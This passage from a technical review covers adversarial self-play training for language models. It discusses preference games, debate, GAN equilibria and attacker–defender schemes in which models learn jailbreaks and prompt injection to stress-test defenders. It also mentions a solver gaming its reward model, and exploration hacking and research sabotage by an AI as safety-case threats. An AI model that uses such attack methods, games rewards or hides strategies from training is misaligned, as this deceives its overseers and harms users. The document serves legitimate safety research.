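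The penalty also preserved variety. Tang and colleagues used self-BLEU to measure how much the wording of 16 answers to the same prompt overlapped. Over three rounds, the overlap rose slightly with SPPO, from 0.751 to 0.758, but fell from 0.747 to 0.691 with the usual KL penalty. Reference policies often spread their probability over several good answers, and staying close to such a policy can preserve those answers.

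Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, trace instability to a more specific error. The same small preference model often gave one answer a near-certain win over another that meant almost the same thing, and SPPO then trained the policy to separate them. Their correction shrinks the win probability P towards ½ according to the similarity S of the two answers:

P_c = ½ + (1 − S)(P − ½)

If P is 0.95 and S is 0.9, the corrected probability is 0.545. A second term pushes the network's internal representations of the two answers apart. On Llama-3-8B, the full method raised the corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 44.8 to 47.5 per cent, while the probability correction alone reached 46.2 per cent.

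The evidence that SPPO was unstable here is weaker. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over three rounds, but with 500 prompts each score has a sampling error of about two points. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose by nine points over the same rounds. The correction also doesn't replace damping, because halving every margin in the three-answer cycle halves the speed of rotation without adding any pull toward the equilibrium.

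The table shows which policy and which game each guarantee covers. All five results assume exact control over the probability of every answer.

| Method | Policy covered | Game covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Last | With a KL penalty |
| ONPO | Average | Original |
| EGPO | Last | With a KL penalty, or original if win rates are exact |
| RSPO | Last | With a KL penalty or certain others |
| S-SPPO | Average | Original, with corrected preferences |

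### One set of weights for both roles

The players in self-play can also have different tasks. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used one model as both a challenger, which writes requests, and a solver, which answers them. A reward model scores the answers. The solver's advantage is an answer's reward minus the average for that request, while the challenger's advantage is higher for requests with lower average rewards. If three requests have average rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the challenger's advantages are −0.4, 0 and 0.4.

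Kuba and colleagues chose shared weights because a separate challenger would need more memory and because adversarial training is known to be unstable. The three-answer cycle shows that a single policy can rotate too, so the second reason is incomplete. Their experiments did not compare shared weights with two separate networks, so whether sharing weights makes training more stable remains open.

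The experiments started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and measured win rates against it on AlpacaEval. Ties count separately, so the original model would win only about a third of comparisons with itself. GRPO on an existing set of requests reached 40.9 per cent. Without those requests, the zero-sum version of self-play reached 40.1 per cent, and a version with an extra reward for quality reached 40.6. When self-play continued from the GRPO model, the zero-sum version fell to 40.0 per cent and the version with the quality reward rose to 43.1. With 805 prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so the evidence for further improvement is modest.

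Some zero-sum runs degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that was useful. The quality reward, which both players receive, prevented such failures, but with it the game is no longer zero-sum.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) argues that the choice of tasks matters more for stability than the reward does. It studies a similar pair, a proposer and a solver, and adds a gate that decides which proposed tasks enter training. When the solver's reward came from agreement among its own answers, a proposer with access to correct answers did more harm than one without, because its clean tasks led the solver faster to answers that agreed with each other but were wrong. With a looser gate, training measures became unreliable well before accuracy on validation problems fell, so a drop in validation accuracy can be a late warning.

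### When the learning signal cancels

Shared weights can also remove the learning signal altogether. If a single number w plays both roles in the game xy, its gradient is w as player 1 and −w as player 2, so the sum is always zero.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, proved that GRPO can fail in the same way. Suppose a model writes G outputs, and the code scores each output y_k in both roles, with reward r_k in one and −r_k in the other. If all 2G rewards enter one group:

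1. The rewards cancel in pairs, so the group's mean is exactly zero.
2. With standard deviation s, the two advantages of y_k are r_k/s and −r_k/s.
3. Its contribution to the gradient is (r_k/s − r_k/s) ∇ log π(y_k) = 0.

If every reward is zero, s is also zero, but then there is nothing to learn from. The cancellation is exact in every batch, so more samples do not help. A KL penalty still produces a gradient, but it only pulls the model towards the reference, so training could look stable while the model learns nothing about the game.

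The result doesn't apply when each role has its own output, such as the separate moves of two players in a board game. In Nie and colleagues' task, one output contained strategies for both players of a game given as a table of payoffs. They avoided the cancellation by rewarding each output for low exploitability, which turns the contest into an ordinary task with a fixed goal. Training with this reward raised the average success rate on unseen games with five actions per player from 2 to 37 per cent, but the rates in the three runs ranged from 14 to 58 per cent. Fine-tuning on solved games reached 61 per cent. The reward-based training collapsed within 500 steps when the effective batch size was only two.

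### Separate baselines for the two seats

Many games favour the player who moves first. Suppose the first player wins 80 per cent of the time, and a win earns 1 and a loss −1. The average reward is then 0.6 for the first player and −0.6 for the second. With a shared baseline of zero, training rewards the first player for many ordinary moves that had little to do with winning. Using each player's average reward as a separate baseline gives the first player 0.4 for an expected win and −1.6 for a surprising loss.

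*SPIRAL* (2025) introduced this correction as role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE), which keeps a running average reward for each game and role. The paper describes it as critical to stable self-play on its zero-sum text games. The model also kept improving under self-play, whereas training against a fixed opponent failed because the model learned to exploit that opponent's strategy.

A running average becomes unreliable when a model plays many games but each one only rarely. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games and expanded their collection to 336 variants. Their baseline, CRAB, combines the average reward from other plays of the same game and seat with a prediction based on the game's rules and size. With five plays per game, the two have equal weight, so if the other four plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline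 is 0.3.

They first fine-tuned each model on games that a larger model had played against itself, then continued with self-play. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Before self-play | Self-play with RAE | Self-play with CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
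| GLM-4-9B | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

RAE's scores typically peaked within the first 40 steps, then stayed well below their starting point for most of the run. The full CRAB method avoided this decline, but it also subtracts an estimate of how good each position is, so the comparison does not test the new baseline alone. A baseline only reduces noise, so it cannot remove rotation. A decline in reasoning accuracy also does not show that rotation occurred.

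### Training debaters

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters on questions about long texts. Judges answered more accurately after reading debates between models trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge, without an opponent, did not have this benefit. Judge accuracy can improve whether the debaters' strategies settle or keep circling, so this result is not evidence of convergence.

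Shared signals cause the same problems in debate. If the training code treats the whole transcript as one output and scores it once for each side, the two gradients cancel. Each debater's reward must therefore apply only to its own words. If the judge tends to favour one speaking position, each position also needs its own baseline. The win rate between two copies of the same debater, averaged over both positions, stays at one half however much they improve, so it cannot measure progress.

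## Training an attacker and a defender

In this game, an attacker model tries to make a defender model misbehave. The attacker rewrites a given request, and the defender receives only the rewritten text. The defender should refuse harmful requests or answer them safely, but still help with harmless ones. A judge, usually another language model, scores the result. Developers mainly want the robust defender, but they can also use the attacker to test other models, a practice known as red teaming.

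### Why the payoffs do not cancel

A defender trained only on harmful requests could succeed by refusing everything. Researchers therefore mix in harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them. AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, but not for gibberish. A further check rejects rewritten requests that have lost their original meaning.

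Because the payoffs no longer add up to zero, the players' average policies are no longer guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, and different equilibria can have different payoffs. Paulus and colleagues nevertheless prove that their idealised game has a unique equilibrium. The defender's best answer to a given text doesn't depend on how often the attacker writes that text, and the KL penalty makes this answer unique. One off-diagonal block of the game Hessian is then zero at the equilibrium, so all the Hessian's eigenvalues there are real and positive, and the training dynamics don't rotate near the equilibrium.

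But the proof lets the defender's answer depend on the original request, which a real defender never sees. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and harmless ones use wordings A and B equally often. The attacker uses A for a share p of the harmful requests, and the defender refuses A and B with probabilities r_A and r_B. The defender gains 1 for refusing a harmful request and loses 1 for refusing a harmless one. Its average gain is xy/4, where x = 2p − 1 and y = r_A − r_B. The attacker minimises the share of harmful requests refused, which is xy/2 plus a term it cannot change. This is the game xy again, so the players can circle even though their payoffs do not sum to zero.

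In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) keep the core of their game zero-sum. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. If one prompt led to an unsafe answer, worth −1 to the defender, the attacker could send only that prompt. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, which is worth at least 0.

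The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. The rewards used in training include extra terms, which Liu and colleagues interpret as constraints on the players. One constraint forbids refusing harmless requests, which rules out the defender used in the proof, since it refuses everything. The proof would need another defender that is safe on every prompt.

### Four schedules

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender in alternating turns of ten steps, freezing one while the other trains. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains attackers with 7 or 14 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 scores how far the defender's answer fulfils a harmful request, from 0 to 1. The attacker receives this score plus a smaller reward for the quality of its prompt, and the defender receives one minus the score. They compare this shared score to the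 link between a GAN's generator and discriminator. Half of each defender batch consists of harmless requests, for which the defender's reward is a helpfulness score.

AdvGame updates two separate models, an attacker and a defender, at every step. The attacker writes two versions of each request, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge picks the better answer to each version, then uses those two answers to compare the versions. Both models train on the resulting preferences, using a DPO loss in the main variant of the method.

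Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' method, trains one model as both attacker and defender at once, using rewards from a safety classifier. It standardises the advantages separately for each role, which they found critical for learning from opposite rewards.

*GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), trained one attacker against many defenders. The attacker started from GPT-5.5 and learned prompt injection, the placing of instructions in material that an AI model reads to make the model act against its user or developer. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting one. The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing its original task.

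### Effects on robustness and usefulness

The first three methods have results for the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives percentages before and after training. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of attack prompts, and the last column covers harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble attacks.

| Method | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
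|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 85.9 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 25.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 88.8 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 100.0 → 94.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 |

AdvGame reduced attacks the most, but its schedule may not be the reason, because the methods also differ in loss, training data and length of training. The tests differed too, as the different starting values show. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's results into their own comparison, which makes AdvGame look worse on harmless requests than it was. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, they list 95.6 per cent answered for AdvGRPO and 81.2 per cent for AdvGame. But the original model answered 95.6 per cent in their test and 82.4 per cent in the test by Paulus and colleagues, so AdvGame lowered the rate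 by only 1.2 points.

Self-RedTeam needed extra fine-tuning on ordinary conversations to remain useful. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter version's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. With it, the win rate was 38.1 per cent, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks was 37.2 per cent, compared with 27.2 per cent without it. AdvGame had a larger side effect on Llama-3.1-8B, whose response rate to harmless WildJailbreak requests fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker that covered too few such requests.

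OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the trained model in scenarios held out from training, fewer than 4 per cent of attempts succeeded. Success rates had fallen steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards, but these models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Wallace and colleagues say they measured excessive refusal, but they give no figures for it in their results section.

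### What keeps training stable

The attacker may need a head start. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both players started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Over three seeds, WildJailbreak attacks against the defender succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time with this head start and 32.1 per cent without it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the second figure had a standard deviation of 17 points.

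The length of each turn mattered less. Switching after every step instead of every ten raised the figure only to 22.9 per cent, an increase well within the variation between seeds. Longer turns add no damping in the game xy either.

Whether averaging helps AdvGame depends on the training loss. In the DPO version, moving averages of the two models generate the training texts. When the current models generated them instead, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent. In a GRPO version, attack success was lower without averaging, at 22.3 per cent compared with 55.6 per cent with it. This is probably because DPO can learn from texts by a slightly different model, while GRPO works best with the current policy's own samples.

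Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in their game, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues describe all their GRPO variants as stable because the defender's helpfulness stayed high throughout. This is a weaker criterion than convergence, since a defender can remain helpful while the two players' strategies keep changing.

### How much a learning attacker adds

Paulus and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that learned only the required output format. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak still fell from 69.6 to 16.6 per cent, compared with a fall to 8.5 per cent when the attacker kept learning. On HarmBench, another attack benchmark, the two versions were almost equal, at 5.1 and 4.7 per cent. Most of AdvGame's gain on these tests therefore didn't require an attacker that kept learning.

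The Self-RedTeam results are similarly mixed. For the 14-billion-parameter model with the extra fine-tuning, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5 per cent of the time after training on fixed attacks, compared with 37.2 per cent after self-play. On DAN, the rates were 10.4 and 10.6 per cent. Wallace and colleagues found a clearer benefit at larger scale, where defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust. A fixed attacker is still a useful baseline for judging whether the second training process is worthwhile.

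### How attackers lose variety

An attacker trained against a fixed defender maximises its average success by repeating its best attack, much as a GAN generator moves all its samples to the point that the discriminator scores highest. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, one tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30 per cent, and the effective number of tactics, which gives rare ones little weight, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 when only the attacker was trained.

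Co-training doesn't always prevent this collapse. Tava (2026) measured the average distance between attacks written for the same request in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, this distance had fallen to 61 to 63 per cent of its initial value in three runs, although the attacks had become much more successful.

Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared co-training the attacker and defender with training the attacker against a frozen defender. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker retained 89 per cent of its variety with co-training and 50 per cent against the frozen defender. Defender updates therefore seem to delay the narrowing, though each condition had only one run. Tava thinks the narrowing probably comes from rewarding the attacker only for success.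 Attacks resembling earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures.

A small difference in success rate can compound over training. Suppose two attacks start out equally common and succeed 50 and 40 per cent of the time, and each update raises an attack's log-probability in proportion to its success rate. With a learning rate of 1, the better attack makes up 95 per cent of the attacks after about 30 updates.

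More randomness in the wording doesn't solve this. Bullwinkel and colleagues rewarded the attacker for less predictable tokens, which raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered their success rate from 83.9 to 73.4 per cent. The attacker still relied on a narrow set of strategies. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead, but have not tested this.

### Populations of defenders

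In preliminary experiments by Wallace and colleagues, attackers trained against a single defender often collapsed onto a few strategies. They report that training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's weaknesses. They don't report how varied the attacks were in either set-up, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In a separate test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the others, which shows that the attacker had adapted to its opponents.

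An example shows why the attacker must be able to tell its opponents apart. Attack A succeeds 60 per cent of the time against defender 1 and 20 per cent against defender 2. Attack B has the reverse rates, and attack C succeeds half the time against both. An attacker that doesn't know which defender it faces should always use C, because A and B average only 40 per cent. If it can test the defender first, it should use A against defender 1 and B against defender 2, and succeed 60 per cent of the time. GPT-Red's trial queries let it adapt in this way.

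### Evidence of cycling and unfamiliar opponents

All four methods were tested on attacks from outside the training game, but only GPT-Red has a published test that bears directly on cycling.

| Method | Changes during training | Test against saved opponents | Result against outside attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO | Rewards fluctuated until about step 500 | None reported | Large gains on WildJailbreak, smaller ones on DAN |
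| AdvGame | Steady rewards with DPO, strong fluctuations with GRPO | None reported | Success of PAIR, an adaptive attacker, fell from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent |
| Self-RedTeam | Defender improved as attacker success declined | None reported | PAIR's success fell from 30.5 to 18.5 per cent |
| GPT-Red | Attacker success repeatedly fell and recovered | Attackers against earlier and later defenders | GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89 per cent of attacks on held-out sets |

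Wallace and colleagues attribute the swings to the defender learning to resist one strategy and the attacker then finding another. To check whether the attacker was forgetting old skills, they tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the earliest. In a pure cycle, some later attackers would do worse against early defenders. The result is therefore good evidence of progress, although it covers only one type of task.

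The gains on outside attacks are also limited. AdvGame's defender, trained only on readable text, still failed against 25.3 per cent of attacks from GCG, which can produce unreadable text. Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, only from 88 to 80 per cent, a difference of four out of 50 test cases.

### Choosing a schedule

Self-RedTeam takes the least compute to try. Each experiment took about two to four hours on four H200 GPUs, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours, and self-play needed no more GPU memory than training the defender alone. Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. The drawback of Self-RedTeam is that the finished defender has also been trained to write attacks, which they consider a safety risk.

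AdvGRPO needs only four A100 GPUs because it trains small adapters instead of all the weights, but it relies on GPT-4.1 as a judge. It suits teams that want separate models and can first train a capable attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend saving the defender when the attack reward first levels off, since further training may only fit the defender to a narrow attacker. Several defenders are worth the extra compute if the attacker can query them and they have different weaknesses.

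## Deciding whether training has reached an equilibrium

Flat training curves are weak evidence of an equilibrium. Rewards also stay flat when the players improve at the same rate, when they circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, and when both have stopped learning. An equilibrium must hold against every possible opponent, including those that never appeared in training, so testing for it requires searching for an opponent that does better than the current one.

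### A cycle that looks like a plateau

Suppose a self-play run saves three checkpoints, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60 per cent of games. Each checkpoint then averages 50 per cent against the other two. A rating system such as Elo, which gives every player a single number, would rate all three the same, and a plot of the ratings would be flat. But each checkpoint loses 60 per cent of its games against one of the others. The value of this symmetric game is 50 per cent, so each checkpoint's exploitability is at least 10 percentage points.

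A mixture that picks one of the three checkpoints at random before every game wins 50, 40 or 60 per cent of the time against A, depending on the pick, which averages to 50. The average is the same against B and C, so none of the three can exploit the mixture. But a fourth player that beats each checkpoint 70 per cent of the time would also beat the mixture 70 per cent of the time.

### Old checkpoints, outside opponents and fresh opponents

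Playing saved checkpoints against each other takes the least compute of any test because it needs no further training. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, testing saved attackers against saved defenders. The test still needs many games. With 100 games per pair, each win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and with 400 games the error falls to 2.5. Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs, and about nine of those will differ from 50 per cent by more than two standard errors through chance alone.

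The resulting table W of win rates gives an exact exploitability for any mixture of the checkpoints in it. If the row player uses mixture p and the column player mixture q, the players could together gain

max_i (Wq)_i − min_j (pᵀW)_j

by switching to their best responses. If both players always use A, this is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 0.1 for each. Nie and colleagues proved that changing every payoff by at most δ changes this number by at most 2δ. If the win rates are accurate to 2 points, the combined gain is accurate to 4. The equilibrium mixture itself can jump after a tiny change in payoffs, so the exploitability is the safer number to report.

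The table shows a weakness only if some checkpoint exploits it. Opponents from outside the run, such as human players or models trained with other seeds or methods, test for a wider range of weaknesses. They can still miss some, because none of them has adapted to this particular player.

The third test freezes the player and trains a fresh opponent against it. The opponent's gain over the value of the game estimates exploitability, but it is only a lower bound because a better opponent may exist. Suppose the player has a flaw that only one opening exposes. An opponent that tries that opening once in a million games has less than a 10 per cent chance of trying it during 100,000 training games. It is therefore worth training several opponents from different starting points and plotting the best gain against the amount of training. If the gain is still rising at the largest amount tested, the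 estimate is too low.

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, ran a version of this test on three kinds of GAN, each trained on handwritten digits and on faces. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell rapidly and its pictures lost all their quality. So none of these GANs had been at a local Nash equilibrium, which agrees with the saddle points Berard and colleagues found. *UCD* (2025) also reports that GANs hardly ever reach a Nash equilibrium in practice.

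### The duality gap

The most expensive of the four tests trains a fresh opponent for each player to estimate the duality gap, the measure of progress in the proofs for preference games. For any zero-sum game in which player 1 minimises L and player 2 maximises it, the gap at (x, y) is

max over y′ of L(x, y′) − min over x′ of L(x′, y)

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In the game with loss xy, if x and y must stay between −1 and 1, the gap is |x| + |y|. When the players circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.5, the loss passes through zero four times per revolution, but the gap stays between 0.5 and 0.71.

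Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, adapted the duality gap to GANs. They split the data into three parts, for training the GAN, training the two fresh opponents and measuring the result. To save time, they started each fresh opponent from the current network in the same role. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data. Their objective is half the usual one, so its value with the best discriminator is −log 2 plus this divergence. Its value with the best generator is at most −log 2, because a generator can always reach that level or lower by copying the data, so the two values differ by at least the divergence.

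On small datasets, the estimated gap went to zero in runs that converged and oscillated at high values in runs where the generator hopped between modes. A GAN that had collapsed to generating a single digit produced a flat curve well above zero, so both the level of the gap and its trend matter. In another run, the gap stayed low until about 40,000 steps, then rose as the generator collapsed. The gap also tracked the quality of SeqGAN, a text GAN.

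The first half of the duality gap, which Grnarova and colleagues call the minimax loss, needs only samples from the generator. For four GANs on CIFAR-10, it correlated with FID at between 0.85 and 0.94. The full gap did as well for three of them, but its correlation was only 0.32 for the GAN without regularisation, possibly because the discriminator was getting worse while the generator improved. Computing the full gap took 27 seconds and the minimax loss 7 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for FID. To apply the same idea to a language model trained with a judge, one can freeze the generator, train a new judge on its answers and the reference answers, and measure how well that judge separates the two on held-out prompts.

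Gradient training can badly underestimate the gap. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, point out that a fresh opponent which starts at a stationary point has no gradient to follow, so the estimate is zero whether or not the point is an equilibrium. The GAN that has collapsed onto one of two equally common clusters is an extreme case. Its discriminator is already optimal against this generator, and the discriminator's score is flat around every generated sample. Neither fresh opponent moves, so the estimated gap is zero, although a generator that moved its samples to the other cluster would lower its loss without limit. The minimax loss does reveal the problem, because it is −0.48, while a perfect generator would bring it to −log 2, or −0.69.

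Sidheekh and colleagues add small random noise to the fresh opponents' starting weights. In the game −½x² + 2xy − ½y², the origin can attract training without being a local Nash equilibrium. With y fixed at 0, a fresh player 1 that starts at x = 0 stays there. If it starts at x = 0.01 with a step size of 0.1, x grows by 10 per cent each step, and the estimated gap is about 0.69 after 50 steps. Noise helps at a saddle point like this one, but small noise would not help the collapsed GAN, whose score is flat in every direction.

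They also doubt a shortcut that Grnarova and colleagues tried, which picks the strongest opponent from saved checkpoints instead of training one. Their concern is that the strongest opponent for the current player may never have occurred during training.

### Games without a Nash equilibrium

The usual argument that a GAN has an equilibrium assumes that the generator can reproduce the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that when it can't, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal noise and w must stay between −1 and 1, so its samples are less spread out than the data. In a Wasserstein GAN, the best discriminator gives each point x the score |x|, because real data tend to lie further from zero than generated samples.

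The best generator has w = 1 and u = 0, with a loss of 0.80. But if the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower the loss to about −1.4 by shifting all its samples to around 3. The discriminator then has to change, and no pair of settings is an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved a similar result for the original GAN loss. If the real data are narrower than anything the generator can make, the best score is −|x|, which draws samples towards zero, and the Wasserstein game does have an equilibrium.

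A mixed equilibrium, in which each player draws its weights at random from a distribution, exists under much weaker conditions. *DUEL* (2026) proves this for a self-play game between two models that work with images and text, assuming the weights stay in a closed, bounded set and the payoff changes continuously with them. The proof doesn't show that training finds the equilibrium distributions, and a single model drawn from one may be easy to exploit.

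Farnia and Ozdaglar's alternative, the proximal equilibrium, lets the discriminator respond a little before the generator's loss is measured. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the objective

V_λ(G, D) = max over D′ of V(G, D′) − λ‖D′ − D‖²

A very large λ gives the Nash equilibrium, and λ near zero gives the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the discriminator responds fully. In the game −½x² + 2xy − ½y², the origin is a proximal equilibrium for λ below 1.5. With λ = 1 and y = 0, player 1's loss changes from −½x² to x²/6, so player 1 no longer gains by leaving the origin. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) bases a convergence measure on this objective. The measure suits GANs better than the ordinary gap, which also penalises good GANs at saddle points.

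### Cycles that attract training

Even if an equilibrium exists, training may settle somewhere else. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) studies a broad family of methods with noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink towards zero. The family includes simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic steps, and methods that take several discriminator steps per generator step. The paper proves that all these methods can converge to a cycle that contains no stationary point.

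A small change to the game xy is enough. Let player 1 minimise and player 2 maximise

xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴)

with ε = 0.5. The only stationary point is still the origin, but player 2's loss now curves downwards there, so the players move away from it. Further out, the y⁴ term holds them back. With small steps, they end up on a cycle in which y swings between about −1.15 and 1.15, wherever they start apart from the origin itself. Extragradient steps solve the pure game xy, but here they end on nearly the same cycle. Success on xy therefore doesn't guarantee success on a game that differs from it only slightly.

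Hsieh and colleagues also constructed games in which an unstable cycle surrounds a good, stable solution. With enough gradient noise, training that starts outside the cycle is likely to stay away from the solution. A cycle like this can at least be detected, because the parameters keep moving and the gradient doesn't shrink to zero.

### How hard equilibria are to find and to check

In 2021, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding even an approximate stationary point of a min-max problem can be intractable. Their proof needed a joint constraint, under which one player's choice limits the other's. The networks in a GAN have no such constraint, so the result left open whether ordinary adversarial training faces the same difficulty.

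Two results from 2026 settled this for players with separate constraints. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems, including computing Nash equilibria, that always have a solution but have no known efficient algorithm. Three months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved without any assumption about PPAD that an algorithm that learns about the game only through values and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

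The theorem concerns a weak condition, that neither player can improve at more than a small rate ε by making a small change. Every local Nash equilibrium satisfies it. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds a point that meets this condition in about 1/ε² steps, but the theorem rules out a fast method for games in general. This also explains why adversarial training has no equivalent of a falling loss curve. If some quantity was quick to compute and always fell by a reasonable amount until the players reached a stationary point, following it down would be such a method.

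The problem is easier if player 2's gain is concave in its own parameters, because the number of queries then grows only polynomially as the error ε shrinks. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) shows that a large class of deterministic gradient methods still needs at least a constant multiple of 1/ε³ queries, so halving the error can take eight times as many. The advantage of concavity supports restraining the discriminator, although a gradient penalty doesn't make a deep network's objective concave.

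These are all worst-case results, and a particular GAN may be much easier. They also concern finding a stationary point, whereas checking one takes only a gradient evaluation. A global equilibrium is hard even to check. Sidheekh and colleagues note that computing the exact duality gap is NP-hard because it requires finding the global optimum of a nonconvex function for each player.

### What a debate safety case needs

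This difference matters for debate as a safety method, where the judge is a human or a model of one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could argue that an AI research agent trained through debate won't sabotage its company's research. The argument requires that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, at which the agent should be honest in most cases. Buhl and colleagues split this requirement into three claims.

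| Claim | Evidence they propose | Weakness they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Models of realistic size can play an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof for the debate protocol | Whether efficient algorithms can construct the debaters is open |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable | None listed |
| This local equilibrium is approximately global | Fast algorithms for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table | Debate is not such a game, and training may stop at a poor local solution |

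The evidence for the second claim is the weakest relative to what is available, since the three-checkpoint cycle would also show diminishing returns. For the third, Buhl and colleagues consider the main danger to be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They call their focus on this danger "mostly a hunch" and have no robust method of ruling it out. They conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

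### Reading success from one player's payoff

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in June 2025, requires a Stackelberg equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues designed it to counter obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits a false claim into so many hard parts that nobody can find the faulty one (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2026). The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge the last step. If neither player can locate the flaw, Alice can't bet reliably, and Bob wins on average.

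The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability used in the original main theorem. An argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most δ changes the conclusion with probability at most ρδ. Suppose Alice almost always knows the answers to her own subclaims and her arguments almost always have stability ρ. Then, if the debate has d levels and the players are within ε/ρ^(d+1) of a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads and Bob follows, Alice answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

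This tolerance can be very small. A claim supported by two thirds of the studies on a drug has ρ = 4. For that claim, with three levels and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees 95 per cent accuracy only if the players are within 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, of equilibrium, where payoffs range from −1 to 1. If payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring Alice's average payoff with a standard error that small takes about 6.6 million debates.

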